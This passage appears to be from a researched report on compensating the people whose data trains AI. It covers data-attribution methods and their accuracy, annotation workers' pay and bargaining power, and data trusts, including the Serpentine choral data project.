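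In 2022 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues developed a related method called datamodelling. They trained many models on different random subsets of the data, then used statistics to work out how including each example affected the results. Developers cannot afford to train a large language model that many times.

Influence functions avoid retraining. They come from the statistics of the 1970s, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted them to deep learning in 2017. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, explain the standard formula, which in simpler notation is:

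I(z, q) = g(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

I(z, q) is the influence of a training example z on an answer q. The gradient g(z) lists how a tiny change in each of the model's weights would change its error on the example, and g(q) is the same list for the answer. The Hessian, H, describes how these gradients change as the weights move, and multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, corrects for this. The raised T means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the results. Influence is high when adjusting the weights to fit the example would also make the answer more likely.

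For a model with billions of weights, H would have billions of rows and columns. Methods such as EK-FAC, which researchers first applied to large language models in 2023, therefore approximate H. TRAK, from the same year, also compresses the gradients. TracIn (2020) leaves out H and compares the two gradients in several versions of the model saved during training.

*Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024) combines the two lines of work by calculating Shapley values for each training step and adding them up, which avoids retraining the model. The values sum to the total reduction in the model's error.

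### How accurate the estimates are

To test these methods, researchers usually remove random subsets of the data, retrain the model, and compare the real changes with the predicted ones. A correlation of 1 between the two means the method ranked the changes perfectly, and 0 means it did no better than chance.

The best result so far is from *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025), which calculates influence exactly by working backwards through the whole training run. Ilyas and Engstrom fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion weights, and removed a random 1% of the fine-tuning data. MAGIC's predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the changes this caused, while TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than guessing. On a small image classifier, MAGIC's correlation was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for older methods. MAGIC became less accurate when they removed 20% of the data.

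Each MAGIC calculation takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* that one calculation can cover a combination of predictions. A scheme that paid people for their effect on one overall test score might therefore need only one calculation, whereas a scheme that paid them for their effect on each chatbot answer would need one per answer. But MAGIC predicts the effect of removing data, so even a perfect version would predict no change from removing A.

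Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, worked with a much larger model, with 70 billion weights and 3.8 million fine-tuning examples. Retraining it repeatedly was impractical, so they took one extra training step on the examples their method ranked highest and measured how much more likely the response became. The increase was 0.39 percentage points, compared with 0.18 for an earlier method. They could run the retraining test on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, where LoRIF scored 0.34 and the far slower EK-FAC scored 0.39.

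Paying for one post would require measuring the effect of one example, which is especially hard. Even when Li and colleagues removed single examples from a set of 1,024 and averaged over 50 pairs of training runs, the correlation was only about 0.40. One reason, as *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) explains, is that training is partly random, so retraining on the same data can give different outputs. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) concludes that leave-one-out, the method of removing one example and retraining, is "not broken, just noisy". MAGIC removes the noise by fixing the starting weights and the order of the data, but a contributor's payment could then depend on where her post fell in that order.

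Forum posts mostly enter a model during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) traced facts through all 365 million passages on which they had pretrained a model with eight billion weights. For 51.5% of the facts, at least one of the ten passages ranked most influential supported the fact. A simple search for matching words found support for 84.5%, but the passages it found had less than half as much effect on the model's answers. A passage can evidently influence an answer without stating it, for example by mentioning the right names. Paying people for influence would therefore send some of the money to those who never wrote down the fact.

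Sindlinger and colleagues ran a more controlled test on GPT-2-type models trained with and without particular sentences. The methods did well on some grammatical patterns. For sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked training sentences contained the pattern. For facts, at most 35% of the top ten mentioned both things the fact connects, such as Paris and France.

A person's contribution is harder to trace when their posts resemble many others'. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, taught invented facts to Qwen3.5-4B, a model with about four billion weights. When one document stated each fact, the attribution method TRAK found about 90% of the right documents. When fifty documents stated each fact, TRAK found fewer than 10%, and another method, EK-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%. The standard scores average over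 a whole document and give little weight to words that the model already predicts confidently. Correcting both problems raised the share of documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points across six methods, so much of the failure seems fixable. However, a developer tracing real posts would not know the right documents in advance, as the researchers did.

### What the numbers depend on

Ghorbani and Zou stress that data has no universal value. If a developer scores its model on programming problems, posts about radiators will look worthless, even if many customers ask about their heating. The method for calculating Shapley values within a single training run requires the test data before training starts, according to *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024). Whoever chooses the test therefore strongly influences who gets paid. Someone whose data improves a test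 result has no obvious claim to extra votes over the model's behaviour.

A contributor's value can also be negative. Ghorbani and Zou treated 22 British health centres as contributors to a model that predicted colon cancer. Nottingham's value was clearly below zero, apparently because patients there who developed the disease were no older than those who did not, unlike in the rest of the data. No one would charge Nottingham's patients money, but if the rule replaces negative values with zero, the shares no longer add up to the total.

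A contributor's value also depends on what other data is in the dataset. If B had never posted, A would have a Shapley value of 60 for the same work. *A Distributional Framework for Data Valuation* (2020) proposes averaging a person's value over many datasets that the developer could have collected. This makes the number more stable, but someone then has to decide which datasets were realistic.

The choice of what counts as one contributor matters most under leave-one-out. If A and B belong to a forum that counts as one contributor, the forum's value is 90 − 30 = 60, although each member's value is 0. *What's a Credit Worth?* (2026) suggests measuring music by catalogue instead of by song, since a catalogue already has one payee, but that payee may be a record company rather than the performers.

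The developer could reasonably count as a contributor too, because the data is worth nothing until someone trains a model on it. If the developer were a fourth participant in the example, and every score were 0 without it, its Shapley value would be 55, while A and B would get 10 each and C would get 15. Including the developer would therefore give it more than half of the money, but the formula does not determine whether it should be included.

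### Copied posts and later training

If A opens a second account and posts the same data again, three identical accounts share the 60. A collects 40, B's share falls from 30 to 20, and the model is no better. *A Marketplace for Data* (2018) uses a similar example to argue that Shapley's conditions are inadequate for goods that people can copy freely. *Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) proves that, when data adds less value the more data there already is, someone who copies her data and submits it under two identities never ends up with less.

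Leave-one-out does not reward copying, but it lets one person erase another's measured value by copying their data. If a stranger reposted C's data, C's leave-one-out value would fall from 30 to 0, while her Shapley value would fall to 15.

Better scoring rules can reduce what a contributor gains by copying data. *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (2019) reports a digit-recognition experiment in which copying raised one party's total Shapley value and lowered the honest party's. A redesigned score removed the gain. Developers can also delete exact duplicates before training. Paraphrases are harder to catch, and a chatbot can write a thousand of them. A strict filter might also remove a similar post that someone wrote independently.

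The developer can also lower payments. In *FU-AUTHOR*, Keating, Torp and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on twenty books, treating fifteen as works whose authors were owed money and the other five as free. They then trained it further on the fifteen and made it partly unlearn the five. The authors' share of each dollar fell from $0.72 to $0.26 under TRAK, and to $0.60 under LoGra, another gradient-based method. Gradients shrink as a model learns a text better, so the books it knew best appeared to matter less.

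The model's accuracy on the authors' text also fell, from 68% to 48%, and few developers would accept that to save on royalties. Further training on the authors' books alone reduced accuracy less, but it lowered their share under TRAK only to $0.65. Ordinary later training is the more realistic worry, because it could shift payments without anyone intending it, and authors could not tell such a shift from manipulation.

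### Annotators

An annotator's contribution should be easier to measure than a forum poster's, because fine-tuning datasets are much smaller than pretraining datasets and the employer usually knows who produced each item. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) reports that influence functions can detect biased ratings in the data used to train a reward model and help non-experts rate more like experts.

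The number of labels a person provides would be a poor measure of how much those labels affect a model. Chen and colleagues note that a small, carefully chosen part of the data can be enough to teach a model to follow instructions well. If ten of 10,000 ratings were a cardiologist's judgments about dangerous drug combinations, losing those ten could leave the chatbot giving harmful advice, while most of the others may be interchangeable. But the ten would be measured as valuable only if the developer's test included questions about drugs.

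A rating guideline is even harder to value. Instructions like those Ricardo Levario drafted can shape thousands of other people's ratings without appearing in the training data, so a tracing method would credit the raters but not the author. To measure the guideline's effect, the company would have to pay raters to redo the work without it.

Paying raters by measured value could also discourage honest disagreement. Ghorbani and Zou found that mislabelled examples had some of the lowest Shapley values, which helps catch mistakes. But if the test treats the company's preferred answers as correct, a rater who disagrees for a good reason will look like one who made an error. An hourly wage avoids this problem, and a negotiated fee can pay for a guideline or rare expertise.

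### Which payments the measurements can support

The measurements are most useful for comparing a few large, identifiable sources. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) proposes leaving out one source at a time and retraining a smaller model in place of the full one. With this method, two news archives covering the same events could both look worthless, as A and B do. With ten sources, though, a developer could train a small model on each of the 1,024 possible groups and calculate Shapley values directly. Results from a small model may not hold for a large one, so they would be a better basis for broad payment bands than for exact sums.

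Payment for each post is much harder to defend because attribution errors are large for single examples and tracing costs are high compared with the money at stake. Chang and colleagues needed an 87-terabyte index to trace a model with eight billion weights, while an equal split of Reddit's data income would give each user only cents. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026) also cautions that attribution scores "alone do not establish copying or entitlement to compensation".

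Paying a forum as a group makes random errors less important, because they partly cancel out over many posts, but it would not correct a bias that affects every post, such as the difficulty of tracing repeated facts. A flat payment is therefore easier to defend where contributors are numerous and largely interchangeable, and like a levy, it needs no record of individual use. *What's a Credit Worth?* objects that flat fees ignore differences between contributions and do not grow with the developer's revenue. The first problem matters mainly for sources valuable enough to measure separately. A simple solution to the second is to make the group's payment a percentage of revenue.

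*A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a possible mixed scheme for creative writing. Every writer whose work a developer uses receives acknowledgement and a share of a licence fee. She receives a small extra payment only when an output closely resembles a rare creative element in her work. This scheme fits the evidence fairly well, since people can compare an output with a text without knowing how training produced the model's weights.

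The same approach would work for voices. When a company clones one performer, she can negotiate a fee or royalty for the clone, because identifying whose voice it is doesn't require a Shapley value. If the company instead pools thousands of recordings into a model that sounds like none of the speakers, a standard rate per hour is reasonable, and the speaker of a rare dialect can ask for more.

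## Annotation work and the power to bargain

Most annotators never deal with the company that will use their work. A vendor sells annotation to AI developers, and a subcontractor often hires the annotators. This arrangement largely determines what annotators can ask for.

### From the laboratory to the worker

Ricardo Levario worked on Google's products through GlobalLogic. Some raters there are a step further from Google than he was, because they work for staffing firms that supply GlobalLogic. There are at least seven such firms, according to *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a study by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity. They often hire people as temps without paid holidays, or as contractors without even sick pay. A worker at one of them, Digitive, recalled a manager warning, "You better get your times down or you won't have a job", and explaining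 that they had not yet secured the project.

Each company in the chain takes part of the price. Time magazine reported in 2023 that OpenAI had agreed to pay Sama, an outsourcing company with an office in Nairobi, $12.50 an hour for labelling violent and abusive text. The workers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour. Sama replied that the $12.50 also had to cover its premises, managers and quality checks. Annotators seldom know what the client pays, so they cannot judge whether such costs justify the difference.

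Annotation workers often do not know who the client is, so they cannot ask it for better terms. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes how Outlier, a platform owned by the data vendor Scale AI, gives its projects code names such as Jellyfish Rubrics and has workers sign non-disclosure agreements. Developers have ordinary reasons to use vendors, since projects are temporary and may need a particular kind of expert for only a few weeks. They may also want to keep an unreleased product secret.

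The client can also end workers' jobs without dismissing anyone itself. In April 2026 Meta ended a major contract with Sama, which then announced 1,108 layoffs in Nairobi (Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026)). By November Sama was winding down altogether (Perrigo's *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (2026)). Workers with claims against Sama may now have to compete with its other creditors.

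American labour law can treat the client as a second employer. In January 2024 the National Labor Relations Board ordered Google to bargain with YouTube Music workers employed by Cognizant, another outsourcing company. Google's contract with Cognizant ended soon afterwards, and in 2025 a federal appeals court set the order aside because there was nothing left to decide.

### What surveys show about pay

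AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed 160 American data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. The median wage was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. Two-thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and about a quarter waited more than eight. Only 30% were paid for this time. For someone on the median wage and hours, three unpaid hours a week would reduce the effective wage to $13.59 an hour, and eight to $11.76.

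Just over half of respondents believed they were training AI to replace other workers, and 36% believed it would replace them personally. One trainer had rated AI output on tasks that involved rating AI.

The researchers tested the questionnaire on union members, then posted it on social media and circulated it through worker networks. People with complaints are probably more likely to see and answer such a survey, so its percentages may not hold for American annotators in general. The pay figures seem less vulnerable to this bias. Two workers in different states at Telus, one of the largest vendors in the survey, each reported earning $14 an hour.

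*How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (Wilson, Mair and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 134 Kenyan annotators, conducted in December 2025 through a messaging channel run by a local workers' collective. The most common pay was $200 to $300 a month, against a national average of $540, and about half of the respondents worked 40 to 60 hours a week. Someone who earned $250 a month for 50-hour weeks would make about $1.15 an hour. Sixty respondents saw graphic material every day, but people who saw more of it did not consistently earn more.

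More than half of the Kenyan respondents said they had worked directly for a large technology company, most often OpenAI or Meta. These companies usually hire annotators through vendors, so some respondents may have meant only that they worked on the companies' projects. Joan Kinyua, president of Kenya's Data Labelers Association, says in WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026) that people who work directly with Meta tend to earn well, while outsourced work pays extremely low wages.

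WageIndicator, which collects pay data, ran its own survey with the association and received 57 responses. Respondents had earned an average of around $200 in the previous month from their main employer or platform. Most earned at least the legal minimum for similar jobs, but none of the women and only two in ten men earned what WageIndicator estimates a self-employed annotator needs to live on after costs such as internet access. The survey took place during the layoffs at Sama, which may have affected who answered and how worried they were.

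*The Economic Impact of the Data Annotation Industry* (2025) is much more positive. Scale AI, which has an obvious interest in the findings, published the report. The consultancy Oxford Economics wrote it and surveyed 914 Americans who work on Outlier, Scale's platform. Of these workers, 94% said income drew them to the work, 91% said flexibility did, and 84% had at least a bachelor's degree.

Oxford Economics emailed a random selection of annotators. This is a better method than posting on social media, though it would tend to miss people who had given up on the platform. Oxford Economics prepared the questions in consultation with Scale and prompted annotators to reflect on things such as their freedom to set their own hours. None of the report's charts shows annotators' hourly earnings, although Scale pays them and must know the figures.

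The two American surveys conflict less than their tone suggests. The union's respondents also valued working from home at hours that suited them, and 34% of them reported a disability. In Scale's survey, 87% used the money to cover living costs. For a quarter, the only other work was freelance, and most of that group were looking for a job. People can value flexibility and still earn too little. Someone who needs to be at home may accept a low wage because few other jobs allow it.

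### Specialists and general raters

Annotation pay varies enormously. Yang, who interviewed ten workers in China and Australia, found that specialists with doctorates or similar qualifications could earn A$400 to A$800 an hour. People who did general tasks, such as drawing boxes around objects in images, often received A$6 a day or less. The specialist tasks were rare and hard to get.

Language and location also affect pay. *From Double to Triple Burden* (Mushro, 2025) reports that audio recordings in the Spanish of Spain can earn more than three times as much as recordings in Latin American Spanish. Half of the 30 Latin American annotators in Mushro's survey said they were paid only sometimes or infrequently. The sample is tiny, but Mushro is affiliated with a data vendor, Sapien AI, so has no obvious reason to exaggerate the industry's faults.

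A qualification raises someone's pay only while the buyer needs it. One scientist told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that a company had recruited experts in particular areas of biology but now gave them the same work as people without advanced degrees.

### What gives a group leverage

A developer buying data has more reason to raise its offer if it would lose something by refusing. When two people supply identical data, the developer can ignore one of them leaving, but not both. Acting together gives them bargaining power that neither has alone, but the developer can defeat them by persuading one to stay.

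Withdrawal also has to deprive the buyer of something it still needs. An annotator who stops work withholds future ratings but cannot take back those already submitted. A forum user who deletes an old post may withhold nothing, because developers already have copies.

Workers also need someone to negotiate with. In the United States, a private employer must generally bargain with a union that a majority of the relevant workers have chosen. Independent contractors, who made up about a fifth of the workers in the union's survey, have no right to require this bargaining. If they agree among themselves on a minimum price, competition law may treat them as a cartel.

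### Actors and their replicas

Film and television actors are in the strongest position to bargain. Audiences want to see particular people, filming stops if the cast walks out, and the studios have bargained with the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, for decades. In 2023 the union went on strike for 118 days, partly over AI.

The resulting contract requires informed consent and payment for digital replicas. According to SAG-AFTRA, these requirements apply whether the producer makes the replica on set or from existing material. A producer also needs an actor's consent before using her name and features in a prompt to generate a fake performer with, for example, her recognisable nose.

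Later agreements added detail. Under the 2025 contracts for commercials, producers normally have to give 48 hours' notice before an actor starts work that involves a replica (DLA Piper, 2025). They can get an actor's consent in advance for commercials they have not yet hired the actor for, but only with a reasonably specific description of the performance. A rule like this would have helped Gayanne Potter, who says she did not know that her contract covered AI. In television animation, a producer that generates any synthetic voice must notify the union and bargain over payment. The two sides also meet regularly to discuss AI, including ways to track the use of replicas (SAG-AFTRA, 2025).

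Replicas also threaten strikes, because employers can keep using them when actors stop working. The 2025 video game agreement, which ended a strike of almost a year, lets performers suspend their consent to new replica material while they are on strike.

The 2026 film and television contract, reached without a strike, covers "synthetic performers", which are generated entirely with AI and do not copy any particular actor. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan* reports that producers do not intend to use them in human roles unless they bring "significant additional value" to the film. This is a statement of intent, and the two sides could easily disagree about what counts as significant. It is still more than most contributors have, since a synthetic performer may draw on the work of thousands of actors without resembling any of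 them.

The studios wanted the contract to last four years instead of the usual three. SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026) says the union agreed only after the employers made the extra year worthwhile. Minimum pay rises by 3% a year until June 2030, according to Screen Global Production's *SAG-AFTRA reveals details of new four-year deal with producers* (2026). More than 91% of those who voted approved the deal, but Dalton's *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* (2026) puts turnout at about 19%. In October, members also ratified new television animation agreements, according to Ray's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New 4-Year TV Animation Contracts* (2026).

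AI can change a lot in four years, so regular meetings like those in animation may be as valuable as the clauses. The replica clauses, like the NO FAKES bill, do not help an actor whose scenes train a model that never generates anyone resembling her.

### What annotators have won

Kenya's Data Labelers Association had about 1,100 members in June 2026. 404 Media's *'AI Is African Intelligence'* reports that the association wants better pay, better mental health services and an end to harsh non-disclosure agreements. Its most concrete result so far is that CloudFactory, a vendor, now offers three- and six-month contracts on new projects. WageIndicator presents this as progress after two years of campaigning by the association, though the company may have had other reasons. The association and Kenya's labour ministry are also drafting a code of conduct for employers, according to WageIndicator's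 *Data Labelers Association speaks up for invisible workers*.

These are modest gains. A six-month contract still leaves a worker looking for work twice a year, and employers can ignore a code of conduct unless the law enforces it. The association has little power to withhold labour, because so many Kenyans have taken up data work that tasks are hard to find. It could not prevent the layoffs at Sama, which were Meta's decision.

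Kenyan courts have given outsourced workers some help. In 2024 the Court of Appeal ruled that content moderators who had worked for Meta through contractors could sue Meta in Kenya. Another ruling covers outsourced workers under the collective agreements of the workplaces where they are deployed, according to The Standard's *COTU hails landmark court ruling protecting outsourced workers*. That may help agency workers in a Kenyan factory more than annotators, whose foreign clients may have no collective agreement in Kenya.

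In the United States, AWU-CWA and TechEquity describe two clearer successes. In 2023 people who rated Google's search results won their first pay rise. Some went from as little as $10 an hour to $14 immediately, with $15 promised by the end of the year. In 2024 workers who wrote help pages for Google through Accenture, a consulting firm, negotiated a union contract. It guarantees remote work, 30 days' notice of layoffs and six weeks' severance pay, and bans keystroke-monitoring software.

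The raters' pay rise suggests that even replaceable workers can win concessions if they embarrass a famous client. But public pressure is less dependable than a contract. GlobalLogic's raters have campaigned for standard pay and paid leave and have alleged retaliation. In 2025 more than 200 people working on Google's AI through GlobalLogic lost their jobs during a dispute over pay and conditions.

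### Forum protests and data strikes

In June 2023, volunteer moderators closed more than 8,000 Reddit communities to protest new charges for outside apps that used the site's data. Reddit wanted AI companies to pay for this data, but the charges were too high for some popular apps. Reddit exempted certain accessibility apps, warned that it could replace moderators who kept their communities closed, and introduced the charges on schedule. Most communities reopened.

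Moderators at Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, achieved more that summer. Many of them stopped moderating because the company had restricted their power to remove AI-generated answers. After about two months, the company agreed to new rules for removing such answers and made commitments about public access to the site's archive.

Individual contributors had less success the following year. When Stack Overflow announced a partnership with OpenAI, some users deleted or defaced their own answers. The company restored the answers and suspended some of the accounts. The site already held these users' answers under a permanent licence, whereas the moderators had withheld work that it needed every day.

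Researchers call the organised withholding of data a data strike. In 2019 Nicholas Vincent, Brent Hecht and Shilad Sen simulated strikes against recommender systems, such as those that predict which films someone will like. They found that a large enough strike could make recommendations noticeably worse, even for people who had not joined. In later work, Vincent and colleagues discussed two other tactics, supplying misleading data and giving data to a competitor.

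The results may not apply to chatbots. A recommender needs fresh information about changing tastes, but a language model can learn how to bleed a radiator from a ten-year-old post. Forum users have the most leverage over new information, such as how to fix a fault in software released last month. But they would have to persuade nearly everyone who knew the answer not to publish it, and this would hurt people looking for help as well as AI developers.

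### New rules for platform work

The EU's Platform Work Directive could help annotators whom platforms treat as self-employed. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. It applies to companies that use automated systems to organise paid work done in the EU, including online work. If the facts show that a platform directs and controls a worker, the law presumes that she is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise.

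This could raise some annotators' pay considerably. One Outlier worker in Portugal told AlgorithmWatch that their real pay was about $4 an hour after counting unpaid work, well below the Portuguese minimum wage. An employee could claim the minimum wage, and possibly pay for time spent training and waiting. But the presumption is not automatic. A platform will argue that it doesn't control people who choose their own hours and can refuse tasks, and surveys showing how much workers value flexibility may support its case.

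Other parts of the directive do not depend on employee status. A platform that suspends a worker's account must explain the decision, and the worker can ask for a human to review it. In the American survey, 31% of respondents had been suspended, and most of them received no pay during the suspension. Platforms must also give workers a private channel for contacting each other and their representatives. This may be the most useful rule for annotators. The sociologist Milagros Miceli points out in the AlgorithmWatch investigation that delivery riders at least meet on the street, while most data workers do not know each other.

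The directive also requires member states to protect people whether they work for a platform directly or through a subcontractor. It does not protect annotators outside the EU, so John, a British student interviewed by AlgorithmWatch, would have to rely on British law. He did 36 hours of paid work for Outlier at $15 an hour and 12 hours of unpaid training, which reduced his effective pay to $11.25 an hour.

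The International Labour Organization, the UN agency for work, could reach further. It planned to complete a convention on platform work at its June 2026 conference, and the draft would protect the right to organise and bargain collectively whether or not a worker is an employee. The Standard's *Kenyan platform workers demand protection against exploitation* (2026) reports that the Data Labelers Association and five other organisations used the occasion to call on Kenya's government for better treatment. But a convention binds only the countries that ratify it, and a country that competes for outsourced work may hesitate to raise its costs.

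### What a good wage would leave open

If a vendor paid its raters well for every hour, including time spent waiting and in training, it would meet most of the claim to payment for those who knew what kind of work they were accepting. This pay would not cover the income they lose if their ratings help to automate their jobs. Severance pay, as in the Accenture contract, addresses part of that loss. A levy on each hour of annotation could also finance a fund for displaced workers.

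Some of these workers could also lose their jobs if their pay rises. Kirn Gill, who rated search results for Telus in Missouri at $14 an hour, expected to lose his job when the state's minimum wage rose to $15. Such fears are reasonable when a client can move work to another country, and they are a reason to apply standards to the client's whole supply chain rather than to one vendor at a time.

Some annotators object to the purpose of their work, which higher pay would not change. One who had labelled satellite images wanted to know that the result was "not something horrible". Another regretted that the work might serve warfare or policing. These workers need to know what a project is for and to be free to turn it down without losing future tasks. A union could bargain for both, and a client could disclose a project's general purpose without revealing an unreleased product.

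Annotators have a harder time bargaining for a say in the model's behaviour. American employers have to negotiate over wages, hours and working conditions, but generally not over product design. GlobalLogic could refuse to discuss how a Google chatbot should answer a moral question, and in any case Google makes that decision.

Working conditions do affect the model, however. Andrew Lauzon, a rater at GlobalLogic, said managers told raters to look things up with Gemini, Google's own AI, because independent research took too long. A union could negotiate longer time limits, which would probably make the ratings more accurate, but the raters would still apply Google's definition of a good answer.

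## Data trusts and other bodies that act for contributors

Annotators can at least threaten to stop work, but most other contributors have no employer to bargain with and nothing further to withhold. Lawyers and technologists have therefore proposed bodies that would hold or enforce contributors' rights for them. The best-known proposal is the data trust, which is based on the trust, an old arrangement in English law.

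### What a trust needs

A trust separates control of a right from the benefit of it. A grandmother might transfer shares to a solicitor on condition that the dividends pay for her grandchildren's schooling. The solicitor, as trustee, legally owns the shares but has to manage them for the grandchildren, the beneficiaries. He may not profit from his position without permission, and he has to account for what he does. If he sells the shares to pay his own debts, the grandchildren can sue him, and they can usually recover the shares from a buyer who knew about the breach. Lawyers call these duties of loyalty fiduciary duties.

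Data trusts are appealing because someone who clicks "agree" probably hasn't read the terms, and the company she is dealing with owes her no duty of loyalty. A trustee would have to read the terms for her and turn down bad ones.

But the grandmother had shares to give, and most contributors have very little they could put in trust. A forum poster could transfer her copyright to a trustee, but Reddit's perpetual licence would still apply to it. Ricardo Levario has no copyright in his rewritten chatbot answers, and Justin Brewer probably has none in what he said on the call that Otter recorded. None of them can put the information itself in trust either, because English courts have generally refused to treat information as property. In *Oxford v Moss* (1979), a student who got hold of an exam paper before the exam, intending to return it, was not guilty of stealing its contents.

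Lau, Penner and Wong (2020) are more optimistic, concluding in *The Basics of Private and Public Data Trusts* that the traditional trust is a "perfectly sensible vehicle" for managing data, particularly combined datasets. Someone who controls a combined dataset can grant or refuse access to it, so a trustee would have something to manage. Someone whose posts are already in a web crawl has no such control.

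Many so-called data trusts are not trusts in the legal sense. Porcaro (2021), in *In Trust, Data*, avoids the term because it has become a catch-all brand for arrangements that may have nothing to do with trust law. In Toronto, Google's sister company Sidewalk Labs proposed an "urban data trust" for a waterfront district but admitted that it would not legally be a trust. The company abandoned the development in May 2020.

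### Delacroix and Lawrence's proposal

In 2019 the legal scholar Sylvie Delacroix and the computer scientist Neil Lawrence proposed data trusts based on the rights of access, objection and erasure in European data protection law, which contributors can use without owning their data. According to the University of Birmingham's *Birmingham Law School researcher contributes to joint report on data trusts*, people would pool these rights, or the benefit of them, in a legal trust, and the trustees would exercise the rights for everyone.

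Pooling weak rights could make them more useful. An objection to AI training is harder for a developer to ignore when a trustee with a lawyer makes it for 50,000 people than when one person makes it alone. The trustee could also negotiate, for example by offering not to object if the developer accepts limits on what it does with the data.

Delacroix and Lawrence imagined many trusts with different terms, rather than one for everybody. One trust might allow only medical research, while another might license data to any company that paid. People could choose a trust and switch if it disappointed them. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI collectively, observes that how much say members have in such a trust depends on whether they can instruct the trustee or can only leave. Leaving is a weak threat once a developer has trained a model on the data,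 so a trust has most of its power before training starts.

It is unclear whether data protection rights can be put into a trust. The EU's Data Governance Act of 2022 describes them as personal rights that an individual cannot waive, so a trustee probably could not own them as it could own shares. A more cautious method is a mandate, in which the individual keeps her rights and authorises someone else to exercise them. She can normally withdraw the mandate at any time, which protects her but makes it harder for the representative to make lasting commitments to a developer.

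Some laws hinder even this. RadicalxChange's *A Letter on Data Governance and Democracy*, from a foundation that campaigns for shared control of data, criticises recent data laws and proposals, some of them for prohibiting people from delegating their data rights. People in the United States often have fewer such rights to delegate because, as the Mozilla Foundation notes, the country has no comprehensive federal law on companies' use of data. In California, however, residents can appoint an agent to ask a company to delete their data.

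### Fifteen choirs

The fullest test of these ideas on AI training data was a choral singing project. In 2024 the artists Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst wrote a songbook of hymns and vocal exercises and recorded 15 community choirs around the UK singing it. Researchers at IRCAM, a French music institute, and engineers at Stability AI helped train AI models on the recordings. Serpentine, a London art gallery, worked with the artists and showed the results in an exhibition, *The Call*, from October 2024 to February 2025. Visitors could sing into a microphone and hear an AI choir respond.

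Serpentine Arts Technologies' *Data Card* lists 483 recordings, totaling about 240 gigabytes. Eight soloists from each choir stood in an inner circle with their own microphones, and the others sang around them. This arrangement matters legally as well as musically, because a soloist's voice may be identifiable, unlike a voice in the back row.

The gallery wanted to see whether the singers could govern the recordings together. According to *My Voice, Your Voice, Our Voice* (Ding, Jäger and colleagues, 2024), Jennifer Ding, an independent data steward, acted as the choirs' main contact and held open conversations on Zoom about how the models would work. She and her colleagues then surveyed the singers' preferences and ran a separate poll on licence terms.

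Respondents' comfort with AI training depended partly on who would train the model. Only 4% were uncomfortable with Herndon and Dryhurst doing so for the exhibition, but over 25% were uncomfortable with people outside the project doing so. Singers who had met the artists and sung their music apparently did not see that as permission for everyone else. A consent form that covers only AI training in general would miss this distinction. Over 92% of respondents were interested in credit for their choir, compared with 34% for credit by name. Some found it dehumanising to hear their singing called "data", while others found the word exciting.

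It is unclear how many people gave these answers. Ding and colleagues report "over 100 responses from each of the 15 choirs", which taken literally means more than 1,500. But elsewhere they speak of hundreds of choristers, so the total was probably just over 100 across all the choirs. The 4% would then be about four people and the 25% about 26. Even so, the gap between the two figures is too wide to dismiss. But all the respondents belonged to choirs that had agreed to take part, so musicians in general may be warier.

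The licence poll was smaller still, with 37 people casting just over 700 votes, or about 19 each, on statements about who might use the recordings and why. They voted using Polis, software that groups people who vote similarly, and it found three groups. One was fairly relaxed about sharing and reuse, while the other two opposed public sharing and commercial use. Despite this, 90% of voters agreed to share the dataset with users who complied with the licence. Around 80% supported non-commercial uses that credited the choirs and passed on the same terms.

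### An intermediary instead of a trust

Serpentine originally planned something closer to Delacroix and Lawrence's idea, and Delacroix's research centre supported the project. In January 2024, according to the minutes in Future Art Ecosystems' *Quarterly Community Calls*, the plan was for a trust to hold the choral data. By the time of the exhibition, the team was "still determining if a trust is indeed the optimal framework", as Dryhurst told Georgia Smith, who was writing for the computing institute BCS. Serpentine Arts Technologies' *Choral Data 'Trust' Experiment White Paper*, which reported the gallery's findings in February 2025, has the word "trust" in quotation marks in its title.

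The quotation marks are presumably there because the gallery did not create a legal trust. It used a company and two kinds of contract instead. The company, which Ding and colleagues call a Trusted Data Intermediary, licenses the recordings to developers and is responsible for enforcing the terms.

The first contract, the Performance Rights Agreement, is between the company and the singers. The singers have performers' rights in their recordings, and the agreement combines these rights so that the company can set terms for the whole dataset. It covers who may use the recordings and for what purposes, how securely users must store them, and how users should credit and compensate the singers. The second, the Data Rights Mandate, is for the soloists. Because their voices may identify them, UK data protection law applies to their recordings, and the mandate lets the company exercise the soloists'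 rights under that law.

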